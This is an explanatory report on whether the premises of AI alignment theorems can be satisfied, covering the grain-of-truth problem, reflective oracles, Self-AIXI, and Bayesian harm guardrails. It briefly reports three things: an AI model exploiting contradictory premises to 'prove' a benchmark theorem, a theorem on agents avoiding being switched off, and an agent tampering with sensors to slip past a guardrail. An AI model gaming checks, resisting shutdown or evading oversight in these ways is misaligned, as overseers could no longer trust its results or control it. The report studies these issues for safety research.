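# Checking whether the assumptions of alignment theorems are ever satisfied

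## What it means for a theorem's assumptions to be satisfied

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the field is experimental, but some of it uses mathematical proof, partly because nobody can test systems that do not exist yet. Like other theorems, alignment theorems have the form "if certain assumptions hold, a certain conclusion follows." The conclusion might be that a learning machine eventually acts almost as well as possible, or that an honest AI can win a debate against a dishonest one. The assumptions, also called premises, hypotheses or conditions, determine which systems and worlds the conclusion covers.

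*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions a simple case from safety engineering. Suppose two detectors each miss a dangerous input at most once in a thousand times. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, both miss at most once in a million times. If they share a blind spot, they may miss together once in a thousand times, and the second detector adds nothing. The proof that independent failure rates multiply is valid in both cases, but it doesn't show that these detectors fail independently. An engineer who relies on the one-in-a-million figure needs a separate reason to believe that they do.

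Alignment theorems for general-purpose AI are scarce. According to *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), alignment theory has few proven general guarantees, and its existing frameworks fit particular toy scenarios. It is therefore worth asking whether anything meets each theorem's assumptions.

### Statements that are true for want of cases

A statement "if P then Q" is false only when P holds and Q does not. If P never holds, the statement is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it vacuously true. For example, "every whale in Lake Geneva is healthy" and "every whale in Lake Geneva is ill" are both true, because there are no whales in Lake Geneva.

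The blog post *Trivial theorems* (The Universe of Discourse, 2008) repeats, without vouching for it, a story mathematicians tell that goes roughly as follows. A journal published a proof that all spaces of a certain kind had some property, and a few months later it published a proof that none of them did. Both proofs were correct, so there were no such spaces, and that ended the research.

A valid proof of a theorem does not show that its assumptions can be satisfied. To prove "if P then Q", one supposes P and derives Q, without having to produce anything for which P is true. Contradictory premises even make the proof easier, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) documents an example from a set of competition problems written for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The problem concerned an infinite repeating word and its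 shortest period N. The Lean translation required that the word not repeat with any period smaller than N, but it did not exclude period zero. Every word "repeats" after a shift of zero letters, so no word met the requirement. An AI model identified the error and "proved" the theorem by deriving a contradiction from the premises, and Lean correctly accepted the proof.

The same worry arises in serious research. The geometry paper *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) checks its argument in Lean while taking a number of published results as hypotheses. It warns that if one of those hypotheses were false as stated, its main theorems would hold only vacuously. During testing, the team's AI agent found wrong claims in two of the published sources. The team then proved sources in Lean one by one, so that fewer had to be taken on trust.

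Reasoning about things that do not exist is not a mistake in itself. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came out of years of work on the Frey–Hellegouarch curve, which does not exist if the theorem is true, as the blog post *Leprechauns Go Universal* (2019) points out. In that case, the curve's nonexistence was the result everybody wanted. Assumptions that nothing satisfies do harm when someone wants to apply the theorem's conclusion to an actual object, as anyone who cites a safety theorem about an AI system does.

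### A theory of constants

The standard example comes from calculus. Consider functions f on the real line for which there are a fixed number c and an exponent α greater than 1 such that, for all x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c·|x − y|^α.

The condition looks like a strong form of smoothness, and it can be used to prove theorems that look substantive. For instance, a correct one-line proof shows that if f meets the condition with exponent α and g meets it with exponent β, then the composition f∘g meets it with exponent αβ.

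Suppose c = 1, α = 2 and two points are at distance 1. The condition lets f change by at most 1 between them. If we split the distance into ten steps of length 1/10, f can change by at most 1/100 over each step, and so by at most 1/10 in total. With n equal steps across a distance d, the total change is at most c·d^α / n^(α−1), which shrinks to zero as n grows if α > 1. Only constant functions therefore meet the condition, so the theorem about αβ applies only to constants. At α = 1 the powers of n cancel, and any straight line with slope between −c and c meets the condition.

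Computational Complexity's *A Thesis to Forget* (2006) repeats a version of this story from a textbook by Robert Strichartz, in which a graduate student wrote a whole thesis on these functions before a committee member asked about their derivative. The derivative is zero everywhere, for the same reason. The blog calls this a rumour, and several readers had heard it with other details. A documented case comes from Jeremy Alm, a mathematician at Lamar University, who said on the podcast My Favorite Theorem (*Episode 94*) that the main result of his dissertation depended on an additional hypothesis. Nothing in the dissertation was wrong, but about four years after he graduated, a Hungarian graduate student proved that the hypothesis held only in trivial cases.

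### Witnesses, and why one must meet every premise at once

A witness is an explicit object that someone has shown to meet all of a theorem's premises. It proves that the theorem is not vacuous, which rereading the proof cannot do. A trivial witness is one so simple that the theorem's conclusion about it is uninteresting, as with the constant functions above. A load-bearing assumption is a premise without which the conclusion no longer follows, such as the independence of the two detectors.

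The word "all" in the definition matters because assumptions that can each be satisfied separately may be impossible to satisfy together. Many numbers are greater than 3 and many are less than 2, but no number is both. The same problem arises in the calculus example. *Lipschitz and Hölder functions*, a set of textbook exercises, states the result for functions on an interval, an unbroken stretch of the line, and the result depends on that premise. On the whole numbers alone, the function f(n) = n meets the condition with c = 1 and α = 2, because two different whole numbers are at least 1 apart and squaring such a distance never makes it smaller. A non-constant function can therefore meet the condition with an exponent above 1, or be defined on an interval, but not both.

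People and machines both miss such conflicts. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) used AI agents to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One translated formula had two hypotheses about a list of zeros, one about its completeness and the other about its order. An AI judge rated the translation faithful, but a later look at the proof showed that the hypotheses were "jointly contradictory". This led Mei and Douglas to add an automatic check for premises that cannot be satisfied.

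For alignment theorems it follows that an example for each assumption in turn, however persuasive, is not a witness.

### Five grades

The cases in the following sections differ in how far anyone has got towards a witness. One scale serves for all of them.

1. Shown false or jointly impossible: someone has proved that the premises contradict each other, or that one of them is false. The Lean problem about repeating words belongs here.
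2. No witness known: nobody has exhibited an object that meets the premises, and nobody has ruled one out.
3. Only trivial witnesses known, as with the functions on the real line.
4. A non-trivial mathematical witness: someone has constructed an object that meets every premise and about which the conclusion is informative. The function f(n) = n on the whole numbers is a very modest one.
5. Measured to hold, at least roughly, in a real system.

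A grade records what people have shown so far, so it can go up or down when someone finds a witness or a contradiction. Grade 3 can mean either that nobody has looked very hard beyond the trivial cases or that a proof rules out all other cases, as with Alm's hypothesis. Grade 4 means that something satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but a particular machine may still not satisfy them.

### Environments, policies, rewards and beliefs

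Many of the theorems concern an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts. The environment is everything the agent acts on, modeled as a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's next observation after each history of actions and observations. A policy is the agent's rule for what to do after each history. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more in total on average. Theorists usually discount later rewards so that the total stays finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

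An agent that does not know its environment may hold several hypotheses about it. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent gives these hypotheses before seeing any data, and the posterior is the set it gives them afterwards. The agent computes the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. After a single head, the probability that the coin is fair drops to about 36%. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data, and several of the theorems below depend on this.

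### Whether users can check a premise, and what happens when it nearly holds

An assumption can be satisfied in very good examples and still be of little use to someone who can't tell whether it holds in their own case. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto Jr. and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem where this happens. Someone has data points, each described by n numbers and labelled yes or no, and wants to know whether a flat boundary separates the two labels before training a classifier that assumes one. If the points follow the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in n dimensions, the test needs roughly √n labelled samples. With no assumption about the points, it needs roughly n, about as many as the training itself. But no finite number of samples can confirm that data are Gaussian. For example, a program could draw an enormous list of Gaussian points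 once and then pick only from that list. Its output wouldn't be Gaussian, because a true Gaussian has zero probability of landing on any fixed finite list, but no one with a sample of practical size could tell the difference.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, get around this by pairing the learning algorithm with a tester that checks the data first. The tester must accept data that follow the assumed distribution with probability at least 3/4. If it accepts data from any source with probability at least 1/4, the learner must, with high probability, come close to the best rule in its class on that source. Acceptance therefore shows that the conclusion is safe to use, even though the assumption may be false. Chen and colleagues adapt the idea to their own problem by adding a third answer besides accept and reject, called "Tantrum",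 for data that are not as expected. With this protection, a tester that works from samples alone needs at least on the order of n^(2/3) samples, where n is the number of numbers in each data point. If n is a million, that means 10,000 samples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

Real systems seldom meet a mathematical premise exactly, so it also matters whether the conclusion weakens gradually as the premise begins to fail. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues consider Gaussian data whose variance differs between directions by a fixed percentage, however small. They prove, to their own surprise, that any method using samples alone then needs at least on the order of n^(2/3) samples, rather than about √n. Someone who had measured the data and found them very nearly standard Gaussian still could not rely on the √n guarantee. A grade of 5, which allows an assumption to hold "at least roughly",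 is therefore worth much more for a theorem that tolerates small errors.

*Why theorems*, an online forum discussion about proofs in alignment, contains two hypothetical examples of proofs with false assumptions, one where the proof is still informative and one where its conclusion fails. One contributor suggests that a proof of safety in a world of Newtonian physics could still be strong evidence of safety in ours, where physics is quantum. Another describes a proof that treats training as a smooth flow. Actual training moves in small jumps, and at a point where the path can fall to either side, a jump carries the system to the wrong side.

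### Guarantees and explanations

How much a failed assumption matters depends on what the theorem is for. Some theorems are meant as guarantees. In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier program certifies that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. They require the model to cover all future effects that bear on safety. If it omits one, the certificate is still a valid proof about the model, but it no longer guarantees anything about the world. A participant in *Why theorems* sensibly suggests that a result of the form "X implies that this system is safe" helps most when we are considerably more confident of X than we already were of the system's safety.

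Other theorems are meant to show how something works. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute on how training shapes what a model does in new situations, asks for theory of this sort. The best-known example in alignment is probably *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with a second room behind it and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. Being off gets the top reward in two of them, and in the other four, an agent that is patient enough enters the first room. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves a general version, in which optimal policies tend to keep options open for most ways of shuffling the rewards. Small games like this one meet every premise, so the theorem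 is not vacuous. However, trained systems are rarely optimal, and the paper cautions that it does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows the problem with reading the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most shufflings of the rewards now favour going to Dreamland. Yet an agent that disliked being off would presumably dislike Dreamland just as much. The count of shufflings depends on how the modeller draws the states, and it does not show which rewards a trained agent will have. This seems to be a sound objection to the forecast, but a much weaker one to the explanation that open options are useful for many different goals. Economists have long disputed whether a theory may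 rest on unrealistic assumptions, and people who defend alignment theorems as explanations are taking a side in that dispute.

The following sections cover prominent theorems with different kinds of assumptions, such as those about what a learner believes, how easily it can recover from mistakes, how evenly two AIs are matched, and how their errors are related. Because these theorems are not a random sample, the share of them that lacks a witness is not an estimate of the share in alignment theory as a whole.

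## Agents that must predict themselves and each other: the grain of truth problem

A Bayesian agent can learn only what its prior allows. If other agents share its environment, its prior must allow for what they will actually do. Their behavior depends on what they expect the first agent to do, which depends in turn on that agent's prior. In game theory, the grain of truth assumption is that each agent's prior gives positive probability to the others' actual behavior.

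### Players who learn to predict each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the central theorem in 1993, for players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees every past move, holds a belief about the others' strategies (the game theorist's word for policies) and always makes the best move given that belief. If every belief contains a grain of truth, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player could gain by switching alone. More exactly, for any margin ε > 0, there is almost surely a time after which the players behave, to within ε, as in an equilibrium where nobody could gain more than ε by switching alone.

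Without such a theorem, it is unclear why Bayesian players would reach an equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose each option a third of the time. But someone who has seen an opponent mostly choose rock might naturally choose paper, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

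The grain of truth assumption limits how badly a player can forecast the opponent's moves. Suppose a player's prior gives the opponent's real strategy a probability of 1/1,000. Then the player's forecast gives any sequence of moves at least a thousandth of its true probability. Over the whole infinite game, the player's total surprise can therefore exceed that of someone who knew the strategy all along by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Because this total is finite, the excess surprise per round shrinks toward zero and the forecasts become accurate. If the prior probability is zero, there is no such bound.

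### Small classes that work and large ones that don't

Every premise holds if each player is certain, and right, that the others play their parts in a particular equilibrium. This witness is easy to find, but it is trivial because no player learns anything.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a better one, based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The example uses a list of strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until someone defects, then defect forever", one for each t, plus one that never defects first. Against an opponent using one of these strategies, it is best to defect once anybody has defected, and otherwise to defect just before the opponent probably will. The best reply is therefore also on the list, whatever probabilities the player assigns to the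 opponent's strategies. The players end up either cooperating forever or, after some finite time, both defecting forever. This witness is non-trivial, so their theorem had a modest grade 4 from the start.

However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The best reply is then no longer on the list.

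The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is too big to fit on a numbered list, even an infinite one, so no prior can give every strategy a positive probability. At most ten strategies can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so the strategies with positive probability always fit on such a list.

Computable strategies, the ones a program can carry out, do fit on a list, but they cause a problem in matching pennies. In this game, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player uses a program to forecast the second player's choice. The second player can run the same program, see which side it rates more likely, and show the other. Every forecast is then at least one bit off, so a surplus of 10 bits is used up within about ten rounds. The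 first player's prior must therefore have given this strategy a probability of zero, although a program can carry it out. This kind of argument, called diagonalization, implies that a forecaster able to learn every computable strategy cannot itself be computable, so its best replies may not be computable either.

If both players try to simulate each other, neither program ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley expects him to think.

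Trying to fix this by adding each missing strategy may never end, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If player 2 adds player 1's best reply to the strategies it considers, player 2's beliefs change, and so does its own best reply. Player 1 may not have considered that new reply, and adding it changes player 1's beliefs, so the process starts again. The theorem requires a class that already contains the best replies of players whose beliefs are over the strategies in that class.

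The problem also affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which gives some probability to every computable environment and plans perfectly. AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world containing a second AIXI. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter considered the grain of truth problem the "most important fundamental problem in game theory and multi-agent systems".

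### Two impossibility results

Several economists proved that the difficulty is not just a lack of ingenuity. John Nachbar's results of 1997 and 2005, as Wyeth and colleagues restate them, apply to repeated games with two properties. No player has a move that is always at least as good as the alternatives, and a player who sees the opponent's move first can secure more than one who commits to a fixed move. Matching pennies has both properties. In such games, no class of strategies meets all four of these conditions:

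- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
- Purity: for every strategy in the class that randomizes, the class also contains a deterministic one, and the randomizing strategy always gives the deterministic one's move more than some fixed probability.
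- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. Suppose the first player has a nearly best reply S in the class. Purity implies that there is a deterministic strategy D such that S plays each of D's moves with more than some fixed probability. Symmetry implies that the class also contains an opponent strategy that works out D's move and shows the other side. Learnability implies that the first player comes to predict this opponent and could then win every round. But S keeps playing D's losing move with at least that probability, so S is not nearly best. The four conditions together therefore have grade 1 on this report's scale, and any theorem that assumed all of them for such a game would be vacuous.

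Dean Foster and Peyton Young identified a different obstacle in 2001. Suppose we add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. Then, with probability 1, the players neither learn to predict each other nor approach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, and the random shifts almost never leave them that way, so the players don't randomize. If they could also predict each other, the one about to lose would switch, and the other's prediction would be wrong.

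### How a reflective oracle works

By Wyeth and colleagues' count, 22 years passed before anyone found a rich class with a grain of truth. It came from reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult and that may answer questions no program could. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than some fraction p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

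Letting the oracle randomize at exact ties prevents paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. If it always returned no, the program would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with even odds. Even odds are also the equilibrium of matching pennies, where each player tries to avoid being predicted.

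Some programs can run forever without producing an output, so their output probabilities add up to less than 1. The oracle can assign the missing probability in any way that keeps its answers consistent with each other.

The first proof that such oracles exist used a fixed-point theorem and gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues gave a construction:

1. List all possible questions.
2. At stage k, choose answer probabilities for the first k questions, using only multiples of 1/2^k.
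3. Check the choices by running the programs in those questions for k steps each. This takes a finite time.
4. If the choices pass, refine them and add the next question. If no refinement passes, go back and change an earlier choice.

Each stage has only finitely many options, and a consistent path exists because a reflective oracle exists. The search therefore returns to any given stage only finitely many times, and its answers converge. This makes the oracle limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, but its output never shows when the guesses are close.

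No program can compute a reflective oracle to a precision chosen in advance. If one could, another program could compute the oracle's answer about itself, without querying the oracle, and then reliably do the opposite. That program would be deterministic, so the oracle's freedom to randomize at ties would not help.

### A class that contains its own best replies

Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies that programs can carry out with coin flips and access to a fixed reflective oracle satisfy the assumptions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The programs can be listed, and the oracle turns each into a complete strategy, so a prior can give every strategy in the class positive probability. A program that refers to its own description can produce a forecast that covers the whole class and also belongs to it.

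The best reply also belongs to the class, and ties are again the difficult part. A program can estimate the values of two moves ever more precisely, but it can never confirm that they are equal. The solution is an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, where V₁ and V₂ are the moves' values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and makes the first move if the answer is yes. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either move is best.

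Bayesian players with priors over this class therefore approach an equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose payoffs they know. In matching pennies, if they care almost only about the current round, they eventually show each side about half the time. Although a Bayesian player never needs to randomize, these players' choices are random because the oracle answers randomly at ties.

The class escapes Nachbar's result because it violates purity, though it satisfies the other three conditions. With the programs numbered, one strategy in the class queries the oracle in round t for program t's next move and then plays the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is a program on the list, so for each one there is a round in which the new strategy is certain not to make the same move. The same construction defeats computable forecasters, but here it produces a randomizing strategy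 that no deterministic strategy in the class can stand in for.

Foster and Young's result fails to apply for another reason. The class is countable, so it can't include payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the forecasts, through the programs that never finish, enough to make two moves exactly equal in value. This reason seems less satisfying than the other because, although computable payoffs lie arbitrarily close to any real ones, payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range are, with probability 1, not computable, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

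The theorem of Kalai and Lehrer thus gets a solid grade 4, with a witness that includes every computable strategy. This witness came somewhat later than the literature suggested. The 2016 paper said that convergence followed "immediately" from its construction, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, it neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the class of strategies. It also said that every player has to know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. The 2016 paper did establish a class of environments that contains agents reasoning about that same class, a result that Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also presents. The paper's convergence theorem covered agents that explore through a randomized method called Thompson sampling, not the purely Bayesian players of 1993.

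The assumption that the players know the game is needed, however, because without it they may never approach an equilibrium, even when their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that fail in this way while playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other always shows heads and wins one third. It could do better, but its prior gives a very high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from its routine, so it never departs and never learns otherwise.

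### An agent that predicts itself

An agent that has to predict its own behaviour can run into the grain of truth problem even when there are no other agents. AIXI chooses each action by searching through all possible futures for the best plan. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that avoids this search. It holds a prior over the policies it might be following and updates that prior on its own past actions. At each step, it estimates how much reward each possible action would bring if it behaved as it predicts afterwards, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Meulemans and colleagues liken this to MuZero, a family of game-playing programs that improve a learned policy a little at a time.

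Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, but they did not show that the proof's assumptions can be satisfied. One assumption is a grain of truth about the agent itself, which requires the policy Self-AIXI actually follows to be in its own policy class. They gave no example of such a class. Another assumption, called "reasonable off-policy", roughly requires the agent's estimates to be sensible about courses of action it does not take.

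A small example shows why self-prediction needs something of this kind. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0.2 or open a door, which is worth 0 in itself. Behind the door are two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the agent knows which is which. But its prior says that, once inside, it would press the wrong button 95% of the time. Opening the door then looks worth 0.05, so the agent takes the safe action. If it opened the door, it would compare the buttons and press the right one. But it never opens the door, so it never sees itself do this, and its mistaken belief is never corrected, even though it perfectly predicts everything that actually happens. AIXI would open the door because it would plan both steps.

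Readers of later papers could easily miss that these premises were open. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's optimal value "under suitable assumptions", and adds that the agent must still explore enough. This is accurate, but it leaves out whether any agent meets the assumptions.

Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing policy class. If policies and environments use the same reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. They did not address the "reasonable off-policy" premise, and they note in a footnote that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policy and environment classes. The 2023 theorem therefore stays at grade 2.

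Catt and colleagues had conjectured that the unproved premise holds for all reasonable classes, except perhaps some exotic ones, but Meulemans and colleagues then showed that it can fail. Their counterexample uses the standard prior that favours simple hypotheses, meaning those that are short when written in a chosen programming language. For a suitable choice of language, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never comes to act as well as its own beliefs allow, even though it has its grain of truth. The same happens to any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead before relying on self-prediction. Cole Wyeth described Self-AIXI's failure in a blog post at about the same time, without a rigorous proof. Because the counterexample depends on a convenient choice of language, it does not rule out a case that satisfies the 2023 theorem's assumptions, but it does show that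 the premise cannot safely be assumed.

Meulemans and colleagues' own repair lets the agent plan further ahead as time passes, without limit, while its calculations become more and more precise. In the example with the door, planning two steps ahead is enough, and a longer chain of doors needs a longer plan. They prove that such agents end up acting almost as well as their beliefs allow, without assuming anything about untaken actions. They also construct an oracle, related to reflective oracles, for which the grain of truth holds. The result has grade 4, but the agent does more and more of the planning that Self-AIXI was designed to avoid.

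Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, keep the short-sighted agent but make it act at random a small fraction of the time. With two actions and random behaviour in 10% of steps, the agent takes each action with a probability of at least 5%, however low it rates that action, so any particular sequence of three actions has a probability of at least 1 in 8,000. If the agent's predictions about what follows such a sequence were badly wrong, at least about 1/8,000 of the error would show up in its ordinary experience. The errors in ordinary experience shrink to zero, so the errors about the sequence do too. Sequences too long for this argument to cover matter little, because the agent discounts distant rewards.

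Kim and Lee conclude that Self-AIXI with random exploration eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible value, and that the margin depends on how often it explores. The grain of truth is the only unusual premise left, and a reflective oracle supplies it, so this version also has grade 4. The same method works for a new agent they introduce, which has no model of its environment and predicts its own future reward. The guarantee compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current position, so it doesn't count losses the agent has already caused by acting at random.

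### What the witness costs

All grade 4 results for large classes depend on objects that programs can at best approximate, and nobody can say how long it will take to reach a given precision. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion also covers only what happens eventually. Wyeth and colleagues think limit-computability makes a grain of truth "at least distantly plausible" as an assumption about people. This falls far short of measuring whether the assumption holds in people or in AI systems, so none of these theorems reaches grade 5.

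The players also have to share one oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in how they break ties and in how they treat programs that never finish, and each yields its own class of strategies. All these classes contain the computable strategies, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether they share any others. So if two players consult different oracles, one player's best reply may be a strategy the other doesn't consider possible, and then the grain of truth is lost. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and write that it is hard to see how anyone could justify it. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

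The assumption is much easier to accept for one agent predicting itself, because the agent can use the same oracle to model both itself and the world. As long as the environment is among the agent's hypotheses, it doesn't have to consult an oracle. The witnesses for the repaired versions of Self-AIXI are therefore more convincing than the one for Kalai and Lehrer's players, even though all have the same grade.

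## Safety guarantees that need the true world among the hypotheses

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses in the prior. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability, and they call a learner misspecified when it fails. Two proposals for AI systems that avoid causing harm depend on realizability.

### What a positive prior probability guarantees

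The 10-bit limit for Kalai and Lehrer's players, with a prior probability of 1/1,000 on the truth, is one case of a general bound. Suppose a learner has a list of hypotheses and gives the true environment, μ, a prior probability of w. It forecasts with the mixture M, the average of all the hypotheses weighted by their prior probabilities. One term in that average is w·μ, and the others cannot be negative, so for any sequence of observations x,

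M(x) ≥ w·μ(x).

A forecaster's log loss is −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Taking logarithms gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w).

The learner's total log loss is therefore at most ln(1/w) more than that of someone who knew the true environment from the start, however long the sequence. If w = 2^−100, the limit is 100·ln 2, or about 69 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), which is small for singling out one hypothesis among so many. The learner's expected loss can then exceed that of the true forecasts by 0.1 nats or more on at most about 690 steps, even if it runs forever. As before, there is no bound if w = 0.

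The derivation never uses the assumption that μ is true. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the same bound holds against every hypothesis on the list. So even a learner whose list omits the true world predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be poor. The essay warns that such a learner's posterior can oscillate forever and that its estimates of something as basic as an average can be arbitrarily bad.

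Forecasting well overall is also not enough for safety. A learner that can lose at most 69 nats in total could lose them all on one forecast, by giving a probability of 10^−30 to something that was certain to happen. The bound allows this error even if the event is fatal. Both safety proposals therefore make the system follow its most worrying plausible hypothesis instead of the average of its hypotheses.

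### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

Both proofs use the fact that misleading data seldom lower the probability of the true hypothesis by much. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. Similarly, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 100.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects its most probable hypotheses until their combined posterior probability reaches β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those hypotheses is highest. It can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action, but does so less and less often.

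Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent never brings E about for the first time, unless the mentor picks the action. Here w is the prior probability of the true environment. The proof considers an altered copy of the true environment in which all rewards drop to zero forever once E happens, and c is the copy's prior probability divided by w. Until E happens, no observation can tell the copy from the original, so their posterior probabilities stay in the same ratio. If β is close enough to 1, the copy remains among the hypotheses the agent considers, and under the copy an action that causes E is worth nothing. Nobody has to define E for the agent, or even think of it.

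The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the agent's class of hypotheses and the mentor's policy is in a second class. The class of environments must contain everything that programs can simulate within certain limits of time and memory, and a program must be able to recognize E within related limits. True rewards must also stay above some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter consider realizability "innocuous" if the class of environments is as large as the set of all environments that programs can approximate in a certain sense.

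However, a large class can force the agent to take extraordinarily improbable hypotheses seriously. If w = 2^−100 and c = 1/1,000, for example, a failure probability of 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10^−35. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could first act alone for a while, after which the truth's posterior probability would serve as a much larger w. This helps against hypotheses that mispredict the results of the mentor's actions, but not against those that differ from the truth only about actions the mentor never takes.

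One of their examples meets the premises, so the theorem has grade 4. In it, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which pays 1, and "tails", which pays 1/2. The example also shows how narrow the guarantee is. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent comes to favour heads, so E is certain to happen eventually, whatever the value of β. Yet for β close to 1, the agent probably never takes the step that triggers E. Both results can hold only because the mentor usually takes that step, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to 99% sure.

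*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. The paper compares this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If every credible member rates an action as safe enough, so does the member who is right.

The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory has prior probability w, and α is less than δ·w. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is at least the true probability of harm at all times and for all actions. Bengio and colleagues say that their bounds depend on the true theory having a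 nonzero prior probability. They list as an open problem how to work with theories that explain only part of the data.

The guardrail was tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average payout of each arm, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. The learner gave each of the 1,024 possible lists equal prior probability, so the truth was always among its hypotheses. This is a non-trivial witness, and the harm bound has grade 4. But the guarantee is vacuous unless α is below 1/1,024, and for 95% confidence α must be below about 1/20,000. In the simulations, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, which kept both explosions and rewards rare. When α was close to 1, it allowed many explosions.

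The premise can also fail while the system is running. One theory may describe when harm occurs, and another may describe when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, the data fit both equally well. If an agent tampers with the sensors, the second theory generates the data, but the designers care about the first. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting the tampering itself as harm, so that the guardrail blocks the first attempt.

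### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

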